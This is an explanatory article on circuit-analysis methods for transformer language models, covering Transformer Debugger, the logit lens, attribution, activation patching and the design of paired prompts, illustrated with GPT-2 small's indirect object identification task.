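# Transformer Debugger and related tools for circuit analysis: logit lens, attribution and paired prompts

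## How a transformer builds its next-token prediction

Transformer Debugger (TDB) is an interactive program for tracing which parts of a small language model cause a given output. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, announced it in the post *Transformer Debugger* on 12 March 2024. A user enters a prompt and asks why the model outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) rather than another. The program lists the parts of the model that contributed most and shows machine-written descriptions of what activates each part. The user can also switch a part off and see how the output changes, without writing code. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called it "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually" (quoted in InfoQ, 2024).

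TDB supports circuit analysis, which is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does from the computations inside it. Before 2024, researchers were already using their own code to run the main methods: the logit lens, attribution and activation patching. These methods all rely on a property of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Its layers affect the output by adding vectors to a running total, so researchers can split the total into the vectors that were added.

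### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. Much of its appeal for circuit analysis is that it is tiny by present standards. It is a decoder-only transformer, meaning that at each position in a text it predicts the next token from the ones before it.

The example prompt comes from *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for TransformerLens, an open-source library that exposes the internals of such models. The prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the natural continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task they named indirect object identification. OpenAI's demonstration videos for TDB use the same task.

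The model first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. In this prompt every word happens to be a single token, and the comma is another, which makes sixteen. The tutorial also puts a start marker in front, so the model processes seventeen positions. For each position, it looks up the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token, and adds a second vector that represents the position in the sequence.

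The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this description its usual form and likened the stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own. Each layer computes its output from a linear projection of the stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

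GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each makes two additions. Attention comes first. An attention layer consists of twelve attention heads that run side by side, 144 in the whole model, and only the heads move information between positions. For a position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$; the weights are positive and sum to one. It multiplies the stream vector at each of those positions by a fixed matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

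$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is a rescaled copy of the stream at position $j$. The attention weights determine where the information comes from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head extracts there and what it writes at the destination. In sentences like the example, Wang and colleagues found three heads in the later layers that, at the final "to", place an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object's name. Their output there raises the score of that same name, so in effect they copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

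The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and passes it through a curved function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which scales that neuron's fixed output vector. The MLP adds the sum of all 3,072 scaled vectors to the stream. Its input includes what the heads of the same layer just added, so a neuron can use information those heads brought from other positions.

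After the twelfth layer, the prediction depends only on the vector at the last position. The final layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. The model then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the vector with a token's column is that token's score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by raising $e$ to each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

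For the example prompt, the tutorial reports a logit of 18.09 for "Mary", which comes to a probability of 70%. "The" and "John" follow with logits of 15.38 and 15.35, and each has a probability between 4 and 5%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for "John", and $e^{2.74}$ is about 15, so the model gives "Mary" about fifteen times the probability of "John".

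### The final vector as a sum

Because every layer only adds, one can write out the last position's final vector in full:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \text{MLP}_l$$

In GPT-2 small, this sum has 157 terms, apart from some constant bias vectors: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each MLP term splits further into 3,072 neuron terms. A component is any part of the model that one can examine separately in this way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) extend this expansion through the unembedding in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so each component contributes separately to every logit.

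This sum can be measured in two ways. The first is to stop it early, say after the sixth layer. The partial sum is a vector of 768 numbers in the same space as the full sum, so the unembedding can convert it into token scores. The blogger nostalgebraist did this in *interpreting GPT* (2020) with a GPT-2 model whose stream is 1,600 numbers wide, and found that vectors from the middle of the network could already be converted into sensible tokens.

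One can also measure how much each term in the finished vector contributes to Mary's lead over John. Subtracting John's column of the unembedding from Mary's gives a direction in the stream, and each term's contribution is its dot product with that direction. With invented contributions of 4.0 from the heads, −1.5 from the MLP layers and 0.24 from the embedding, the total is the observed lead of 2.74.

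A direction of this sort is necessary because the stream's 768 coordinates mean nothing individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Rotating the neurons would change its behavior, because the curved function acts on each neuron separately, so there is at least some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful units.

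### What normalization does to the sum

Layer normalization complicates the arithmetic because it divides by $\sigma$, which depends on the entire vector. Removing one head's output changes $\sigma$, which rescales the contributions of the other 156 terms. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and shift do not cause this problem. They are fixed operations, and Heimersheim notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) that they can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

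The usual fix is to freeze $\sigma$ at the value it had in the actual run. The logits are then a sum of layer contributions. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a closely related form of normalization. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, the shortcut is reasonable because the scale depends on the whole stream, while only a few directions in the stream usually matter to any one component.

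Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured what the shortcut costs. For each head in GPT-2 small they computed two quantities on 1,000 stretches of text. One was the head's contribution to the correct token's logit with $\sigma$ frozen. The other was the actual change in that logit after they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and let $\sigma$ adjust:

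$$\text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r - c)\,W_U$$

where $r$ is the final vector, $c$ the head's output, $\text{LN}$ the final normalization and $W_U$ the unembedding. The average discrepancy between them came to 49% of the average size of the actual change. In a version of GPT-2 small that the team had retrained to work without normalization, it was zero.

That is a large error, though it should be smaller when comparing two tokens. A changed $\sigma$ rescales the whole score, so a 1% shift moves a logit of 18.09 by about 0.18 but a lead of 2.74 between two tokens by only about 0.03. Early readouts have a similar problem because a partial total has its own standard deviation, and the analyst must choose between that value and the one from the end of the run.

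### Direct effect, total effect and circuits

Later layers are a bigger complication than normalization. A vector from halfway through the network contains information that later layers have not yet used, and it may not point toward any sensible token. A component can also matter a great deal without adding anything directly to the answer's logit, if its output changes the behaviour of later components.

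According to Wang and colleagues, the model uses heads of this kind on the example sentence. Some heads act at the second "John" and mark the name as a repeat. Other heads carry that signal to the final "to", where it steers the copying heads away from "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. The heads that detect the repeat can't affect the prediction directly, because only the vector at the last position goes into the unembedding, and only another head can move their result there.

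Causal analysis has a standard vocabulary for this. The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the output without passing through later components. The total effect is the whole change in the output when someone alters the component, including the changes it causes further on. Suppose $Y$ is the logit of interest and an experimenter replaces a component's output $c$ with some other value $c'$. In the definitions that McGrath and colleagues use:

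$$\text{total effect} = Y(c \to c') - Y$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(c \to c',\ \text{all other components held at their original values}) - Y$$

The repeat-detecting heads have no direct effect on the final prediction, but their total effect can be considerable. (Some authors use other names. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, call the result of the first experiment an indirect effect, because they treat the prompt as the cause and the component as a stop on the way from prompt to output.)

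McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on factual statements and found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of deleting a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect of deleting a helpful component to be at least as large, because the deletion removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components. But after they deleted one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally push down the leading token did so less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

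The direct and total effects of deleting a component can differ widely. Suppose a main component adds 3 to a logit, and a backup adds 3 only when the main one is disabled. Deleting the main component then has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of zero. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small on the name task. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main copying heads together, other heads compensated, and the correct name's lead shrank by only 5%. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing in the normal run.

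A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Formally, the model is treated as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them, and the circuit is a subgraph. For the name task, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads, sorted into seven classes by function. Researchers use the term loosely, and Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, calls it "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined". In some work, the nodes are properties of the text that the model represents internally, which need not correspond to single heads or neurons.

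Single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to read. Researchers look for directions with clearer meanings by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features.

### What each method asks

The logit lens shows which tokens the model already favors after a given layer. Applying it after each layer at the final "to" reveals where "Mary" first scores higher than "John".

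Attribution shows which components contributed to the prediction. Its basic form divides Mary's lead among the terms of the sum, so it measures only direct effects. The copying heads score high, but the heads that detect the repeated "John" score zero, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

Activation patching helps identify which activations carry the difference between two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a near-copy in which Mary does the giving, which changes the right answer to "John". The experimenter then replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other and lets the model finish. The model recomputes everything downstream of the swap, so the change in the output is a total effect. A head that detects the repeated name can therefore have a measurable effect even though its direct effect is zero.

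## Turning a behaviour into a measurable question

"Why did the model say this?" has too many answers to investigate. When GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", part of the reason is that a noun phrase usually follows "gave a drink to", that drinks usually go to people, and that "Mary" has already appeared in the sentence. These reasons favour "John" just as much.

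So an investigation starts by narrowing the question to the kind of contrast that users put to TDB, such as why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" at this point in the prompt. "Mary" is the target token, whose prediction needs explaining, and "John" is the distractor token. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the target's logit minus the distractor's.

The sentence comes from Wang and colleagues and is the running example from here on. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, they measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model favoured the right name over the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that are neither name.

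### Contrastive explanation

The idea that an explanation needs to say why one thing happened rather than another is older than language models. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton used the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India starved rather than another country with the same drought, but India's failure to store food might. Lipton held that we explain a contrast by finding a cause on one side that has no counterpart on the other.

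He compared this to a controlled experiment, and noted that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not happen. Nobody can observe that world, so people look for a similar case instead. Circuit analysts have an unusual advantage because they can run the same weights on the same sentence with one name changed.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports an objection from Ruben, who argued that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special theory. The objection matters little for circuit analysis, where contrasts are useful because a contrast between two tokens can be computed as a subtraction.

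*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) used that subtraction on text classifiers. The method projects a classifier's last hidden vector to keep only the part that separates two classes. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the approach to language models. In their example, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods for measuring each input word's influence usually scored the last word, "from", highest, which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when the alternative was "walking", "stop" did.

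One of their methods erases an input word $x_i$ and measures how the two candidates respond. With $q$ as the model's output for a token, $y_t$ as the target, $y_f$ as the distractor and $x_{\neg i}$ as the input without that word, the score is:

$$\big(q(y_t|x) - q(y_t|x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f|x) - q(y_f|x_{\neg i})\big)$$

A word that helps both candidates equally scores zero.

Yin and Neubig then asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based one and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain was small, but the grammar tests were more persuasive. If a sentence needs "themselves" rather than "herself" because of the word "teenagers", a good explanation should point to that word. The contrastive methods did this better than the ordinary ones, which did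 not always beat random scores.

Even with a good question, researchers still have to choose a method. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compared several contrastive methods on GPT-2 small, using the name task among others. In one sentence, the model had to choose "has" over "have" because the subject was "report". The paper's own method, which divides the logit difference among the input words, identified "report". The gradient and erasure methods did not, and their results differed from one another.

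### Choosing the measure

Researchers have several ways to put a number on the preference for "Mary", and each is blind to something.

| Measure | In the example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Mary's raw score | Whether a component raises "Mary" alone or many tokens at once |
| Logit difference | Mary's score minus John's | Anything that raises both names equally; whether "Mary" rose or "John" fell |
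| Probability | Mary's share of the total | Most changes near 0 and 1 |
| Log probability | The logarithm of that share | Further gains once "Mary" is the top guess; which rival lost ground |
| KL divergence | Distance between two complete sets of next-token probabilities | Which tokens moved, and whether the change helped "Mary" |
| Rank or accuracy | Whether "Mary" comes first | Every change too small to alter the order |

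Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. It is nearly linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour gets the same credit regardless of what other components contribute. It also cancels out the effects of components that promote names in general. This is convenient for studying which name the model picks, but it leaves out important components when the question is how the model comes to produce a name at all.

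The change in probability, by contrast, depends on the starting probability. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" and leaves every other logit unchanged. The same addition raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.1% to 0.7%, from 30% to 76%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

Taking logarithms fixes the low end but not the high end, since a log probability can't rise above zero. The *difference* between two log probabilities has no such ceiling. It equals the logit difference, because the softmax subtracts the same constant, $\log Z$, from every logit:

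$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = (\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \log Z) - (\ell_{\text{John}} - \log Z) = \ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}$$

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the whole output with that of the original run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\, \log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary and is zero only if no token's probability has changed. This makes it useful for a behaviour that no single pair of tokens captures. In the name task, where about half the probability is on other tokens, it also includes shifts between "the" and "a" that are unrelated to Mary.

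The logit difference can make damage to the model look like restoration, which is worth checking for every time. When the right answer to a prompt is "John", John's logit is high. An intervention that merely damages the model will tend to flatten the output and lower that logit, which moves the difference toward "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two tokens' logits separately. They also advise computing several measures by default, since this takes almost no computation compared with running the model.

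### Building a pair of prompts

A logit difference on one sentence shows how strongly the model prefers "Mary", but not what in the sentence caused that preference. To find the cause, the analyst needs a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is changed just enough that it does not. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) remarks that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". In its experiments on multiple-choice questions, one kind of corruption changes the symbol of the correct option and another changes its content, so each addresses a different research question.

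The two prompts in a pair should differ in only one fact, and their tokens should line up. Activation patching normally copies each activation to the same position in the other run. If a two-token name replaces the one-token "John", every later token shifts by one and activations are copied to the wrong positions. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only single-token names. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) applies the same constraint to prompts made of worked examples by requiring each input and each output to keep its token count.

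The next step is to run both prompts and check the model's predictions. The model should clearly favour "Mary" on the clean prompt and "John" on the corrupted one, or show no real preference on the corrupted one if the change only removed information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests dividing each measured effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores. If the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, this means dividing by a number close to zero.

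One pair is not enough, because GPT-2 might generally assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John", or favour whichever person the sentence names first. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects so that such biases would average out. But averaging can also hide differences between prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franco and others that traced a circuit for each prompt in the name task and found that the circuits fell into recurring families. The templates are therefore worth examining one by one before merging them.

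Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that constructing good prompt pairs is the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely to a few standard tasks. Their software builds the corrupted prompt in each pair from a template and includes two methods that need only clean prompts.

### Three corruptions of the example

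The smallest change is to swap the repeated name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and makes "John" the right answer. The names are still introduced in the same order, and one of them still occurs twice. This pair can reveal components that track who the recipient is, but not a component that detects only that *some* name has occurred twice, because its output would be the same on both prompts.

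Even this one-word change alters two facts, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The recipient's name changes from "Mary" to "John", and their position changes from first-named to second-named. Changing only the name requires swapping the names throughout: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Three words now differ from the original, but the recipient is still the person named first. The aim is to change as few facts as possible, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to that.

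Another option is to replace the repeated name with a third one, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Now no name repeats and either Mary or John could get the drink, so the logit difference should shrink toward zero rather than change sign. Because both candidates stay in place, this pair can reveal the components that respond to repetition. Wang and colleagues often used a stronger version with three unrelated names, like "Alice and Bob ... Carol". It keeps only the grammar, so it reveals more of the components involved but less about what each one does.

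The last option keeps the text unchanged and adds random noise only to the embedding of the second "John". Meng and colleagues introduced this technique in 2022 to study how models recall facts, using noise with about three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The noise obscures both which name it is and the fact that it is a name, so the comparison can show that the position matters but not which property of the word mattered. The noisy input also doesn't correspond to a real sentence, so it has no correct answer to use as the distractor.

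### Noise against replacement

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether these choices affect the results. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences from the name task, either with noise or by swapping in the other name. They then restored each attention head's clean output in turn and counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

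Zhang and Nanda found different heads with noise than with replacement, but with either one they found at most one of the three main copying heads, whichever measure they used. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three with nearly every combination of corruption and measure, but never found the heads that steer the copying away from "John". For the copying heads, at least, the location of the corruption mattered more than its type.

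Zhang and Nanda also looked at why noise gives odd results. After a name swap, the copying heads kept their usual attention pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, their average attention weight on the recipient fell from 0.58 to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Restoring the steering heads recovered all of the lost logit difference in the swapped sentences but only 49% in the noisy ones. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, but call their evidence tentative.

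Noise exaggerates effects in some cases but not others, so one cannot simply correct for it. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times higher than replacement did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, replacement gave results up to four times sharper than noise did.

The choice of measure matters most clearly for heads that push against the right answer. In the swapped sentences, the original recipient's probability was already down to 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most three points, barely more than the 2.7-point cutoff for detection. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two known harmful heads, while measuring the logit difference caught both. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.05%, and measuring probability missed both heads.

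Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement and the logit difference, with noise used only when no replacement of matching length exists. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they copied activations only from clean runs into corrupted ones. Nanda also co-wrote the 2024 guidance, so its agreement with these recommendations is hardly independent confirmation.

In 2026, Makou and colleagues kept a copying task fixed, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits looked different for rare and common words. Yet connections found with one set of words generally worked on the others, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. So when two sets of prompts yield different circuits, the model may still be using one mechanism for both.

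### Where the set-up fails

Logits score only the next token, so they are harder to use when an answer spans several tokens. If two names begin with the same token, their logit difference at that position is zero. A researcher can add the shared token to the prompt and measure where the names diverge, or use only single-token answers, as Zhang and Nanda did by keeping the numbers in their arithmetic prompts small. Some prompts have many right answers. For "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all the endings above 45 and subtracted those of the endings below it.

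A distractor can also be a word the model never seriously considered. "Mary" will beat "helicopter" by a wide margin, mostly because of grammar. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives an everyday example of the problem: thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they chose it over tea. Better distractors can be found among the model's own top guesses. In the bottle-of-milk sentence, "the" scored about as high as "John", and using it as the distractor would change the question to why the model names a person at all. For factual prompts, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) lists the possible answers in the prompt itself. This gives the model the alternatives to consider, but it is then answering a multiple-choice question rather than simply recalling a fact.

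The most common fault is probably that the two prompts in a pair differ in more ways than intended. Swapping "John" for "Mary" changes the giver's gender along with the name, which is another reason to use many random names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) pairs each sum with an unrelated sum of the same length, so the numbers and the answer all change, and the comparison alone cannot separate their effects. The prompts can also differ too little. When the same paper studies repeated sequences, it replaces the tokens that indicate the answer, and does so in every repetition, because the model could still get the answer from a single intact copy.

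## Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens

With a target, a distractor and a pair of prompts in hand, a cheap next step is to find out how far into the network the preference for "Mary" appears. The logit lens does this with parts the model already has. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and treats it as the finished vector, sending it straight through the final normalization and the unembedding. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, write the readout as:

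$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer this is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer it is the output the model would give if someone deleted every layer after $\ell$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make this explicit by expressing the real output in terms of the same vector. With $F_k$ for whatever layer $k$ adds:

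$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero.

The method needs no training, and a single run of the model produces $h_\ell$ for every layer and position. The sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens, so the twelve layers and the initial embedding give 182 readouts, each with a score for every token in the vocabulary.

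### Why an unfinished vector can make sense

It isn't obvious that the logit lens should work. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer before doing anything else. The rotations would lose no information, yet the unembedding would turn every vector but the last into gibberish.

He gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so keeping the old coordinates takes no effort, while a rotation has to be learned. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. (Twelve steps of one twelfth have a sum of squares of 1/12, against 1 for a single full step.)

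These are only tendencies. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that only the last layers have to match the unembedding, and that earlier layers may store a concept along any direction that works for the next computation. Using the logit lens means assuming that all layers use the final layer's coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues tested that assumption on Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, by comparing how the stream's numbers vary together at different layers. These patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. The logit lens has another weakness, which is that it sets the later layers' additions to zero. If those layers add much the same vector on every prompt, the unembedding normally receives a stream that includes this constant, but an early layer's vector doesn't have it yet.

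Even when the coordinates match, it is a little surprising that the lens can detect concepts the model is not about to output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers a best guess at the reason, using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word. In other contexts, the same retrieval would lead directly to the output "basketball". If the model uses the same direction for the concept in both cases, that direction should partly align with the word's column in the unembedding.

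### The first observations on GPT-2

In 2020, nostalgebraist examined the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, mainly using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. For "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at one stage "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") and later the correct "oregressive". For "model with 175", the top token was at one stage "million", but the final prediction was a comma, though the text continues with "billion".

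Looking only at the top token makes the change seem more abrupt than it is, so he also plotted the rank of the final top token at every layer. In most cases, that token ranked near the top by the middle of the network, and the remaining layers mostly reordered a short list of candidates.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the initial embedding gives back roughly the input token. After a single layer, however, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. He had expected a much more gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late layers resembling the output.

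He qualified this after readers objected that KL divergence is not a true distance. The jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller when measured from the input's side. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257.

One of his examples shows why the distinction matters. The prompt opened with a sentence about people who say "plasma" and mean a state of matter. A second sentence began "Other times, when people say", so the obvious next word was "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word ranked poorly at that position until the last few layers. In the layers above the *first* "plasma", the word stayed unusually visible. The model had evidently kept enough information to copy the word, even though the lens barely showed it in most layers at the position where it was needed.

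### Reading the grid

The usual display is a grid with token positions along the bottom and layers up the side. Each cell contains the top token for that layer and position, and its colour represents one number. *PatchLens* (2026) lists probability, rank and entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) as common choices for that number.

The model predicts the next token, so the column above an input token shows candidates for the token that follows it. The column above the first "John" shows candidates for what comes after "John", and "Mary" should appear in the column above the final "to". It helps to print the actual next token at the top of each column, and nostalgebraist also outlined the cells whose top token matched the model's final one. Reading up a column then shows when that token first appears and whether it stays. The layer where it first appears can differ from the layer where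 it appears for good, so an analyst should say which one they are reporting.

A grid is good for noticing things, but a line chart of a few chosen tokens is better for comparing them. The chart for the example would follow the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" up the final column:

$$d_\ell = \text{norm}(h_\ell)\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

where $u$ is a token's vector in the unembedding. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, describe such a curve as a series of renormalized partial sums. The copying heads that Wang and colleagues found are in the later layers, so one would expect the curve to stay fairly flat until it reaches them.

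The renormalization alone can change the curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stream's dot product with the Mary-minus-John direction is 6 and its standard deviation is 3, so the curve is at 2. The next layer adds a large vector unrelated to either name, which raises the standard deviation to 4. The curve falls to 1.5, although no component has written against "Mary".

The same probability can also correspond to different ranks. In an example from *LLM Microscope* (2025), a token with a probability of 0.01 may rank first after an open-ended "The" but much lower after "Harriet Tub", where one ending should have nearly all the probability.

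For multiple-choice questions, researchers often look only at the answer letters. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four option tokens against one another at each layer, groups them by their final rank, and averages over many questions. The drawback is that one option always comes first, even in a layer where all four rank far below ordinary words. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports both the answer-letter and full-vocabulary readouts for models that label news as real or fake. In the middle layers, the top token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter. The full ranking is therefore worth checking before describing a middle layer as leaning towards option B.

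### What a readout leaves open

If "Mary" ranks first at some layer, the model would output "Mary" if it produced its output from that layer. Later layers can still overwrite the token, as they did with "million" in the GPT-3 abstract, so the final output may be different.

Inferring from a word's low rank that the model lacks the information is also unreliable. The "plasma" prompt shows that a model can carry information it will need later without the word ranking near the top. A low rank means only that decoding this vector with the logit lens does not yield the word.

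The lens also does not identify which component is responsible for a change in the readout. Between one layer of GPT-2 small and the next, twelve heads and an MLP write to the residual stream, and the readout reflects their sum along with everything written earlier. Projecting one component's output separately is a different method. A token can also be readable even if no later layer uses it, and only an intervention can test whether one does.

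### Models and concepts it cannot read

The logit lens worked better on GPT-2 than on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with a similar design. It gave little useful information on GPT-Neo, so nostalgebraist tried running each intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it, which helped only partly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

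The logit lens also worked poorly on BLOOM and on the smallest OPT model, which has 125 million parameters. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the *input* token rather than a plausible continuation. An analyst who expected the input token to disappear after one layer, as it does in GPT-2, would be badly misled.

Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias that is harder to notice because the readouts can still look sensible. They averaged the probability of each token over many positions, once for the lens and once for the model's real output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. It was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

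With a bias that large, one can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers without seeing the prompt. A token's rise across layers may therefore come from the lens's bias diminishing rather than from anything the model has computed about the text.

Some failures come from the vocabulary and would remain even if every layer used the same coordinates. Many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two has no token of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the restriction to single tokens as a limitation of newer lenses too.

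A single token can also cover several concepts. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) uses the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for which the lens scores "bug" above "insect". All senses of "bug" share one vector in the unembedding, so the score for "bug" cannot distinguish the software sense from the animal. The paper similarly notes that English tokens in the middle layers do not establish that the model computes in English. The review of Anthropic's paper suggests that English tokens might reach the top of the list more often because they have longer unembedding vectors, which would make their scores vary more.

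### Common tokens and misleading ranks

Part of a token's score does not depend on the prompt or the layer. The final normalization ends by adding a learned shift, and multiplying that shift by the unembedding gives a fixed amount that raises or lowers each token's score. This amount differs between tokens and tends to be higher for common ones.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner, measured the effect in GPT-2 small and found a correlation of 0.656 between the fixed term and the logarithm of a token's frequency. The post also measured how the lens ranked the model's eventual top token on 60 prompts. At layer 0, the median rank was 43 with the fixed term included and 910 with it subtracted, so the fixed term made it look as if the model had almost found the answer at the start.

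In another experiment in the post, a heavily pruned version of a different lens beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. These are often the correct next token, so a readout that always ranks them highly scores well without using the prompt.

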